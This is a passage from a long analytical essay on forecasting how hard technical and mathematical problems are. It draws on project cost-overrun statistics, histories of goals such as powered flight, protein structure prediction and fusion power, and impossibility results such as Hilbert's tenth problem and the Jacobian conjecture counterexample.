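Unlike most unsolved problems, a large construction or software project usually has a written estimate from before the work began and accounts of its final cost. The people who build roads, dams and payroll systems also know how to build them, so the errors in their estimates show how much uncertainty about effort remains once the method is known.

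Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected project records for more than two decades. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou describe a database of over 16,000 projects. For 11,011 of them, they divide the actual cost, adjusted for inflation, by the estimate at the final decision to invest. About 51% of these 11,011 projects cost more than the estimate.

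*The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) uses a slightly older version of the database, with nearly the same averages, and also gives the share of projects that met their budgets.

| Project type | Projects | Average overrun | On or under budget | Overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
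| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

Flyvbjerg's best-known figures are bleaker. According to *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* cites Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, which found that 91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule or both. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 51%. They differ partly because the 2014 figure covers only very large projects and the 2023 figure also counts late ones, while about half of the database consists of IT projects, many of them small.

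Even the worst average overruns are small compared with the uncertainty about how hard unsolved problems are. An overrun of 238% means a project cost 3.4 times its estimate, or about half an order of magnitude more. The 1976 Montreal Olympics cost 8.2 times the estimate, and the Sydney Opera House cost 15 times.

### Whether IT overruns have an average

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Among the 4,677 with usable cost data, the median project cost exactly what was estimated, but the average was 1.8 times the estimate. The most extreme overrun was a small software customisation budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That one project adds about six percentage points to the average overrun.

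The researchers fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimates. In their fit, the probability density falls as the cost ratio to the power −2.3, so the chance of exceeding a given ratio falls as that ratio to the power −1.3 (α = 1.3 in the Pareto model). Among these projects, the chance of costing more than t times the estimate is therefore (2/t)^1.3. A lognormal distribution fitted significantly worse. The tails were thinner for hours of work (α = 1.6, from 158 projects) and for schedules (α = 2.3, from 962).

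A Pareto distribution has a finite average only if α is above 1, and a finite variance only if α is above 2. With α at 1.3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the average of a sample settles very slowly. The estimate of α depends on where the tail begins. When the researchers counted only projects above some cutoff between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, α fell below 1, and they concluded that IT overruns have no finite average. The average of a sample would then keep growing as the sample grew, because every so often a new overrun would be large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

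This conclusion rests on roughly 100 of the 4,677 projects. Overruns also have a limit, since an organisation eventually cancels the work or runs out of money. The finding is more convincing as a warning about averages from small samples. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found an average overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects, a third of the later figure. Differences between the organisations sampled could explain some of the gap.

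### How one fault spreads

If a fault in one part of a project causes faults in others, errors in the estimates for those parts no longer cancel out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from a lightning strike depends on how many trees stand next to one another.

They tested the idea with a simulated IT system of 300 components, each with an expected cost of one unit. Of these, 148 could not affect any other component, 150 could affect one to five others, one could affect 25 and one could affect 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units, and every component linked to it, directly or through others, overran by the same amount.

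Suppose the faulty component overruns by 140 units and affects two others, which affect nothing else. The total cost rises from 300 units to 720, or 2.4 times the estimate. If it affects 75 others, the total is 10,940 units, more than 36 times the estimate.

The simulated costs fitted a power law with α = 1.5, but only above 28.7 times the estimate, whereas the tail in the real data began at twice the estimate. The researchers also took the 280-unit maximum from their real data and chose the links themselves. The simulation therefore shows that linked parts can produce very large overruns, but not that they caused the overruns in the real data.

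If links between parts cause the fat tails, projects made from many identical, separate units should have thinner ones. In the 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues put solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines in this group. These had an average overrun of 12% and an α of 2.63, compared with 54% and 0.97 for everything else. This fits Cotton-Barratt's point that repetition makes effort predictable. But these four types had the lowest average overruns in the database, and the researchers chose them after seeing those averages, so the comparison was almost certain to favour them.

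The combined figure of 0.97 is poor evidence that cost overruns on bridges or nuclear plants have no finite average, because about half of the projects in the larger group are IT projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* finds that IT is the only one of the 23 project types with an α of 1 or less.

### Overruns and the log-uniform prior

Suppose a problem's difficulty is log-uniform between 1 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and someone estimates it at the median, 1,000. The table compares the chance of exceeding that estimate with the records for IT projects and 245 large dams. The IT column uses the fitted power law, and the dam data come from *Should we build more large dams?* (2014).

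| Final cost or effort | Log-uniform prior | Large dams | IT projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times the estimate | 45% | 20% | 11% |
| More than 3 times | 42% | 10% | 6% |
| More than 10 times | 33% | | 1.3% |
| More than 100 times | 17% | | 0.07% |

The share of IT projects that cost more than ten times their estimate is somewhat higher than the fitted curve implies, but even twice the fitted share would be under 3%. Nuclear projects overrun more than dams. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) finds that about a fifth of nuclear projects overran by more than 200–300%, which means they cost at least three or four times their estimates. The power law gives a higher probability than the log-uniform prior only beyond 1,000 times the estimate, where the prior stops.

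A project that has overrun its estimate is also more likely to be finished with a doubling of effort than a typical open conjecture is to be solved. On the fitted curve, an IT project that has already cost twice its estimate has a 59% chance of finishing before the cost doubles again, provided nobody cancels it. For conjectures, the dated lists imply only a 19% to 29% chance of a solution per doubling of effort, if effort grows at 2% a year.

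### Spacecraft and a fusion reactor

Research programmes involve more invention than roads do, yet most of their recorded overruns are also well below a factor of ten. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews NASA's major projects every year. According to GAO's *NASA* (2026), the 18 projects in development had a combined overrun of nearly $4.7 billion, and 14 of them reported no new overrun or delay in the past year. About $3.5 billion of the total came from the Orion crew capsule, which has cost about 1.5 times its baseline of $6.8 billion. According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), three of 53 projects account for almost half of all overruns since 2009.

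The size of the James Webb Space Telescope's cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used. The telescope cost about $9.7 billion, nearly twice the baseline of about $5 billion that NASA set in 2009 and almost ten times the roughly $1 billion that planners had expected in the late 1990s.

The schedule for ITER, an international experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, has also slipped repeatedly. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists target dates for the first plasma of 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2025. Under the 2024 plan, operation starts in 2034, 28 years after the 2006 treaty that established the project, instead of ten. The delay is much smaller relative to the plan made in 2016. ITER (2024) expects to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant, in 2039, four years later than in that plan.

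ITER's *Press conference* puts the extra cost of the new plan at €5 billion. The project was still working to that plan in mid-2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ITER's director-general, Barabaschi (2025), wrote that the project's governing council had approved spending only until the end of 2028, and that national governments still had to agree. ITER is an experiment, so its final cost will reflect only part of the difficulty of making fusion power economical.

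### Disputes about the data

In 2018, construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that Flyvbjerg inflates overruns by measuring them from the budget at the decision to build. They preferred the budget at contract signing, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the contract budget is the right baseline for judging contractors, but that the earlier budget shows how well informed decision-makers were when they committed the money.

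A funder facing an unsolved problem needs the earlier baseline, and perhaps an even earlier one. NASA sets its cost baselines near the end of preliminary design, when a project team should have finished developing the technology. In 2026, 17 of its 36 major projects had not reached that point. NASA measures its official overruns from these baselines, so they leave out much of the period when a project is most like an unsolved problem.

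The records also leave out cancelled projects. The IT study excluded them because organisations seldom record their final performance, and the researchers expected that including them would make the results worse. Suppose that of 100 projects, 80 finish for less than twice their estimates, ten finish for more, and sponsors cancel the other ten after spending twice the estimate. Only 11% of the finished projects more than doubled in cost, but the cancelled ones would also have needed more than double, which brings the share to 20% of the original 100. GAO's totals will have a similar gap, because when NASA discontinued SLS Block 1B, an upgraded version of its moon rocket, GAO announced that it would no longer count the rocket's projected overrun of $229 million.

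Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 transport projects was unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the original study had acknowledged this, and argued that organisations that keep good records are probably better managed than most, so true overruns are likely to be larger. This is plausible for the IT companies, since only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. But the wider database also uses auditors' reports and academic studies, which may concentrate on projects that went wrong. Outsiders can't easily check which bias is larger, because many project owners share their data only under non-disclosure agreements. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) still maintained that the results came from flaws in the method.

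The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg mainly blames optimism and deliberate underestimation, and rejects explanations based on changes in a project's scope. If planners deliberately quote a low price to win approval, the overrun exaggerates how uncertain they were. If the project grew after approval, the final cost is for a larger job than the one they estimated. In either case, real uncertainty about known methods is smaller than the overruns suggest.

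### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg recommends reference-class forecasting, in which a planner collects the overruns of similar past projects, decides how much risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and raises the estimate accordingly. Half of past Olympic Games overran by more than 118%, and a fifth by more than 273%. A city with a $5 billion estimate would therefore need to budget $10.9 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or about $18.7 billion for an 80% chance.

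The correction protects against ordinary errors better than extreme ones. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists increases of 10% to 200% for IT projects. On the fitted curve, a 200% increase would have been enough for about 94% of the projects in the 2022 study, but it would have raised the estimate for the $1,500 project that cost $425,000 to only $4,500.

The expected overrun also depends on which projects count as similar. Large dams overran their estimates by an average of 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere, so a planner in Asia who relied on the North American record would set aside far too little.

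Fusion plants have no record of overruns yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how planners of STEP, a British programme to build a prototype plant, combine the records of fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport projects. Whether fusion plants will overrun in the same way is uncertain. Even if they do, these records can only correct the cost estimate for a particular design, and can't be used to estimate the chance that the design works. The same correction can't be applied to proving the Goldbach conjecture, because there is no design on which to base a cost estimate.

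## Histories: technical goals reached suddenly and goals still not reached

Engineers know how to build a road or a dam before they start, but in 1900 nobody knew how to build an aeroplane. Technical goals with no known method resemble unsolved problems more than construction projects do. People reached some of these goals soon after experts had called them remote, but have still not reached others after decades of well-funded work. A sudden success can make a goal look easy in retrospect, but under the threshold model hard goals are also reached suddenly.

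### Jumps in technological trends

The most systematic search for sudden progress is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of the tallest building and the fastest Atlantic crossing, and measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

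Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred. Many of these jumps came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. The researchers found only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, and these affected 12 trends.

AI Impacts had gone looking for jumps, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to a base rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that there was no formal procedure for choosing cases. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* instead starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. Its author judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 12 of them with big jumps, and that 18 probably had not. If a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the author guessed, the share is 8% instead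 of 32%. The 8% is rough because these judgements mostly came from reading each technology's Wikipedia entry.

The causes of the ten clear jumps vary a good deal. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump in Atlantic crossing speed made by the first non-stop flight, in 1919, to aeroplanes reaching the necessary range. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they could not set the Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone who had followed their speed and range could have predicted the jump.

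Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics, on a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass of material, and on a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

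Other jumps had little to do with difficulty. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a huge ship was a good idea. It lost money for years. Its size was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier data better.

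The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, that was some 2,000 years' worth of progress at once, but a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

### Records that improve a little at a time

Video game speedrunning provides much cleaner data. Players compete to finish a game as fast as possible, and a public website records each new best time. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) analysed 1,731 records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. The typical percentage improvement shrank as a power of the number of records so far, with an exponent of about −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first.

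Individual improvements varied around this trend by up to a factor of about seven in either direction. Lasting changes of pace were rarer. Only a few of the 25 categories switched abruptly from slow progress to fast, and none seemed to do so twice. On machine-learning benchmarks, where the data ended in 2021, the fitted model implied that at most about one in 50 improvements would be ten times the recent size.

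Erdil and Sevilla also considered whether records might come from pure luck. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. After N attempts, the chance that the record survives k more is

N / (N + k),

because the best of all N + k attempts is equally likely to be any one of them. This is the Pareto distribution with α = 1, so doubling the number of attempts gives an even chance of a new record. The total number of attempts should then grow by a factor of about 2.7 between one record and the next, and at a steady rate of play the gaps between records should grow just as fast.

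Instead, the gaps stayed roughly constant or lengthened slowly. Exponential growth in the number of attempts could explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla distrusted it as an explanation because a freely chosen growth rate can fit almost any series. Players also learn from one another, so later attempts are better than earlier ones.

A speedrunner who saves two seconds has visibly made progress, but someone trying to build the first aeroplane may improve the wings for years and still have nothing that flies.

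### Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, after a little over three years of experiments. Fred Kelly, their authorised biographer, wrote in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown* that they had spent less than $1,000 in cash, and would have spent less than $2,000 even if they had paid themselves.

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had far more money than the Wright brothers. In 1896 he flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for 3,300 feet, according to Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History*. The War Department then provided $50,000 for a machine that could carry a pilot. Financial History (2017) describes a staff that included a chief engineer, seven machinists and three carpenters. The full-sized machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before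 the Wrights flew.

Langley therefore spent at least 25 times as much as the Wrights and failed. An extra dollar would probably have helped him very little, because the design was unsound and the pilot could barely control the aircraft. The threshold model treats all effort as alike, but Langley's spending was clearly less productive than the Wrights'.

Neither budget includes the work of earlier experimenters. In preliminary research, *Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) uses patents to trace that work. Aeronautics patents grew by 5% to 7% a year in the main countries until about 1905. If total effort grew by 6% a year, half of all the work up to 1903 happened in the final 12 years of that period. Much of the work was on balloons, though, which accounted for more than half of aeronautics patents before 1900.

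Even the people trying to build flying machines had low expectations. After a bad season of gliding in 1901, Wilbur predicted that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*. Orville remembered him saying it would take a thousand years, while Wilbur later said his prediction had been 50. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that flight would take one to ten million years, as IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* recounts.

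That same month, according to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that enlarging a machine without changing its shape increases its weight with the cube of its length but its wing area only with the square. A machine twice as long therefore weighs eight times as much but has four times the wing area. This is correct, and it helps to explain why Langley's enlarged model broke up. But it limits only how far a given design can be enlarged and doesn't rule out a better design. Kelly unfairly presents Newcomb as having declared flight impossible. A passage quoted by Today in Science History shows that Newcomb thought the twentieth century would quite likely discover the forces needed for fast flight between continents.

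The main change between 1901 and 1903 was better data. The Wrights' gliders had produced less lift than the published tables predicted, so the brothers built a small wind tunnel and, in only a few months, tested 38 wing shapes at 45 angles each. They found that the tables, compiled by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, were largely right, and that the error was in a coefficient for air pressure that engineers had accepted for almost 150 years.

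Most people didn't notice the Wrights' early flights. The longest flight in 1903 covered 852 feet, and by October 1905 Wilbur could fly 24 miles, but the newspapers in Dayton, eight miles from the field, printed almost nothing about them. Patent applications rose sharply only after public demonstrations around 1906. Flight seemed sudden to the public at a different time than it did to the Wrights, and for a different reason.

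### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence of amino acids was a famous open problem for about 50 years. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the contest's usual score, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

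In protein structure prediction, the best team's typical score on the hardest targets was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020, with a median of 92 across all targets. *A glance into the evolution of template-free protein structure prediction methodologies* (February 2020) judged that prediction without a known similar structure still needed a lot of improvement. The review highlighted a successful prediction of a 256-amino-acid chain from a 2014 contest.

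AlphaFold 2 came from a small team at DeepMind, and its final training run took a few weeks. Determining the roughly 170,000 protein structures it learned from was a larger effort, which took laboratories half a century. At a commonly used rough figure of $100,000 each, replacing those structures would cost $17 billion. Deep learning turned that data into a method for predicting structures, so counting only DeepMind's budget would make the problem look thousands of times cheaper to solve than it was.

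How much of the protein structure prediction problem AlphaFold solved depends on how the problem is defined. *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (2022) concludes that AlphaFold can produce models close to experimental quality for the vast majority of proteins and protein complexes (several proteins bound together). *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods in Protein Bioinformatics* (2025) is less positive about complexes and about the flexible loops within a protein. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) lists further gaps, including the effects of single mutations, the different shapes one protein can take, and the binding of antibodies to their targets.

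Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), in a passage added later, credits AlphaFold 3 with remarkable results on proteins combined with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The threshold model fits the original task of predicting one structure for one chain quite well, but it fits structural biology as a whole badly, because people redefine the problem after each success to include what is left.

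### Commercial fusion

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for fusion power that estimated when a demonstration plant would be running under five levels of funding. With the largest budget that researchers could usefully spend, it would be running by 1990. With three smaller budgets, the dates were 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, roughly what the government was already spending, the planners expected that a plant might never be built.

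Spending rose until the early 1980s and then fell. Adjusted for inflation, it has mostly been below even the lowest of the five levels since then. The missed dates are therefore weak evidence that the planners underestimated the difficulty, because the dates depended on an effort that nobody made. They are still some evidence, since ITER, the kind of large test reactor that such a plan requires, is decades late for reasons that include engineering as well as money.

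In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California achieved fusion ignition when it fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The facility had opened in 2009 and had originally aimed to do this by 2012. The fusion energy was only about 1% of the roughly 300 megajoules the lasers drew from the grid, so building a fusion power plant remained an open problem.

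Private funding for fusion has since grown quickly, with companies reporting a record $4.48 billion of annual funding in the industry's 2026 survey. Fusion is still unproven at commercial scale. The lack of success so far is compatible with Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate that more fusion research would be well worth its cost, because Cotton-Barratt gave only even odds of success within 100 times the effort so far.

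### An HIV vaccine

When American officials announced the cause of AIDS in April 1984, they hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. There is still no licensed vaccine. Funders spent roughly $800 million a year on the search through much of the 2010s, so lack of money explains less of the delay than it does for fusion.

The best result for an HIV vaccine came from a trial of about 16,000 people in Thailand. In 2009 researchers reported 51 infections in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group, a reduction of 31%. Researchers then tested a modified version in South Africa, but stopped giving it in 2020 after 129 infections in the vaccine group and 123 in the placebo group. Two large trials of a different vaccine also failed.

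HIV mutates quickly and persists in the body's own cells. Vaccines against measles or smallpox produce immunity like that of people who recover, but hardly anyone recovers from HIV. These obstacles should lower the probability p that a solution exists, though they don't prove that a vaccine is impossible.

A drug may do much of what people wanted from an HIV vaccine. In a 2024 trial, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received injections of lenacapavir every six months became infected. Unlike most vaccines, the drug has to be given repeatedly, but it shows how people can achieve the purpose of a goal without reaching the goal itself. A funder estimating the benefit B of a vaccine now has to subtract what the drug already provides.

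### Driverless cars

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose car could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. The best car drove a little over seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In the 2010s, companies promised driverless cars for ordinary people within about five years. Those dates passed, and by 2022 the industry had spent roughly $100 billion and had little to sell.

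Part of the difficulty was showing that the cars were safe. A car can handle almost every situation it meets and still be unfit to sell. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. A company relying only on death counts would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers.

Driverless cars then arrived gradually. In 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix. By early 2026 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Its cars still worked only within mapped areas, and nobody could buy a car that would drive itself anywhere in any weather.

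If success means a paid ride with nobody at the wheel, D for the driverless car is the effort made by about 2020, but if it means a car that can replace every human driver, D is greater than the effort made so far. The model's all-or-nothing benefit describes the driverless car poorly because, unlike a mathematical conjecture, it has been useful for years while still unfinished.

### What a log-uniform prior predicts

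On the threshold model, observers see no solution and then a solution, whether D is ten researcher-years or a million. Suddenness is therefore equally likely whether the problem is easy or hard, so observing it shouldn't change the odds between the two.

The Wright brothers and the Manhattan Project both succeeded abruptly, but at very different costs. The Wrights spent $2,000, something like $60,000 in 2018 dollars, and the Manhattan Project cost about 400,000 times as much after adjusting for inflation. The effort people had made by the time they succeeded, along with any work they borrowed, is therefore evidence about D, but the abruptness of their success is not.

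The log-uniform prior predicts that if effort grows by a constant percentage each year, a solution is equally likely in any year. The Wikipedia sample allows a crude check of this prediction. For 11 of the sample's 12 big jumps, all but printing, the author counted the years from the technology's beginning or from 1750, whichever was later.

| Years until the first big jump | Technologies | Expected if equally likely each year | Expected with a constant hazard of 1% a year |
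|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 55 | 4 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 55 to 110 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 110 to 165 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The even spread fits slightly better, but 11 cases are too few to be conclusive. The sample leaves out technologies that haven't jumped yet, and a big jump doesn't always solve a problem.

The prior gives a single goal a modest chance of success over a long period. Suppose the highest plausible difficulty is a thousand times the effort so far, and total effort doubles every 12 years. The chance of success within 50 years is then about 42%, so we would expect about two of five such goals to succeed in that time. The five histories here show a similar split, but that is no evidence for the prior. People remember these cases because of how they turned out, and a list chosen to include both successes and failures will show a mix whether or not the prior is right.

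### Warning signs

A funder would like to know which goals are close. Three obvious signs are measurable partial progress, an agreed benchmark and a known physical obstacle.

| Goal | Partial progress | Benchmark | Apparent obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Gliders, and Langley's model in 1896 | None agreed | Weight grows faster than wing area | Reached in 1903 |
| Protein structure | Slow until 2016, then fast | CASP score | Vast number of possible shapes | Largely reached in 2020 for single chains |
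| Commercial fusion | Steady improvement over decades | Energy out compared with energy in | Heat escapes and materials wear out | Not reached |
| HIV vaccine | One weak result, not repeated | Infections in trials | Almost nobody recovers naturally | Not reached |
| Driverless cars | Rapid from 2004 to 2005 | Races, then crash rates | Rare situations | Partly reached from 2020 |

None of these signs separates the goals that were reached from those that were not. Fusion had better measurements of partial progress than flight did, and the HIV trials had a clear benchmark. A respected scientist derived the apparent obstacle to flight from a correct formula. The CASP scores were an early sign in 2018, but only two years before the solution, and many specialists were still cautious.

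Expert disagreement is no better a sign of how far away a goal is. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, suggests that experts usually disagree about which methods will work right up until one does. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project expected the bomb to fail completely, and few of those racing to build a laser believed in the design that won. Korzekwa also suggests that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before a famous one. Korzekwa drew both patterns from cases that AI Impacts had already collected, and gave about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four patterns is mostly wrong.

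A natural example may help show whether a goal is possible. Birds fly, proteins fold, stars run on fusion and people drive cars, so all four goals were physically possible in some form. An HIV vaccine has no comparable example, which is a reason to doubt that it is possible. But a natural example doesn't indicate how hard the goal will be to reach, as fusion shows.

The cases also differ in how quickly people could test an idea. The Wrights could measure a wing in an afternoon, and a computer can compare a predicted protein structure with a known one in seconds. A large HIV vaccine trial takes years and thousands of volunteers, and a new fusion machine can take decades to build. Faster testing lets people try more approaches for the same money, so D in dollars is plausibly lower when tests are fast. Driverless cars are a mixed case, because a company can test them every day but needs hundreds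 of millions of miles to detect the rarest failures.

Anyone who knew the outcomes could easily find some such difference between any two successes and any two failures. A fair test would be to score goals that are still open on how quickly people can test ideas, then wait to see which goals they reach.

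## Histories: problems that proved impossible, false or badly posed

After more than 40 years of failed attempts, nobody knows whether an HIV vaccine is impossible or just hard to make. In mathematics, by contrast, people can sometimes prove that a problem has no solution. Anyone using the box model has to choose a starting value for q, the probability that a problem has no solution, and the record of mathematical problems can help them choose it.

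### Proofs of impossibility

Greek geometers wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass. Starting from a length of 1, those tools can produce only lengths expressible with whole numbers, arithmetic and square roots. A circle of radius 1 needs a square with sides of √π. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so no sequence of steps, however long, can produce √π, and D was always infinite for this problem.

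Sixteenth-century mathematicians found formulas, using only arithmetic and roots, for solving equations of the third and fourth degree. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula solves every equation of the fifth degree. This had little practical effect, because numerical methods give the solutions to any number of decimal places. Évariste Galois then worked out which equations do have such formulas, and his work grew into a large part of modern algebra.

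In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of 23 problems for the new century. The tenth asked for a method of telling whether any given polynomial equation, such as x² + y² = 5, has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such method exists, as the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) recounts. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, showed that for any program one can write an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program stops, so the method Hilbert wanted would also solve Turing's problem.

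An impossibility proof saves the effort people would have put into further searching. If 50 researchers would otherwise have continued for 20 years, it frees 1,000 researcher-years. It also leaves narrower questions open. Matiyasevich's proof rules out a single method for all equations, but methods exist for many particular kinds. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* also credits the tenth problem with opening new areas of research. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October 2026 release includes a 62-page proof that no general method exists for solutions in fractions either.

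### The continuum hypothesis

Hilbert's first problem was the continuum hypothesis, which states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that nobody can disprove it from the standard axioms of set theory, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that nobody can prove it from them either. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict one another.

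A simpler example shows how such a proof can work. Fractions and real numbers both obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, but 2 has a square root among the real numbers and none among the fractions. So nobody can deduce from those rules alone whether 2 has a square root. Similarly, Gödel and Cohen described two universes of sets that satisfy the standard axioms, one in which the continuum hypothesis holds and one in which it fails.

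In the threshold model, both a proof and a disproof from the standard axioms have infinite difficulty, but showing this took finite work. Mathematicians disagree about whether this result settles the problem. Some are still looking for further axioms that would give an answer, so the Simons Foundation describes its status as complicated. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom note that if one of their 68 Erdős conjectures turns out to be independent of Lean's axioms, no AI system can prove or disprove it on any budget.

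### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, with each new number calculated from the originals by addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby inputs give different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, implies that if the numbers are also complex, distant inputs give different outputs too.

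In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) writes it as a map from (x, y, z) to these three polynomials:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with some algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies it by computer.

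Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For polynomials of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. According to the post, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

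Whether the Jacobian conjecture counts as an impossible problem depends on the goal. A funder seeking a proof in three dimensions would never have got one, but the question of whether the conjecture was true was answered after 87 years.

Failed attempts to prove a conjecture are evidence against it, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether people also looked for a counterexample. Suppose someone is initially 90% sure that a conjecture is true, and thinks the difficulty of a proof is log-uniform over six orders of magnitude. If mathematicians search the first three of those orders only for a proof and find none, the chance that the conjecture is true falls to 82%. If they also search just as hard for a counterexample without finding one, and counterexamples are as hard to find as proofs, the chance stays at 90%.

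### The luminiferous ether

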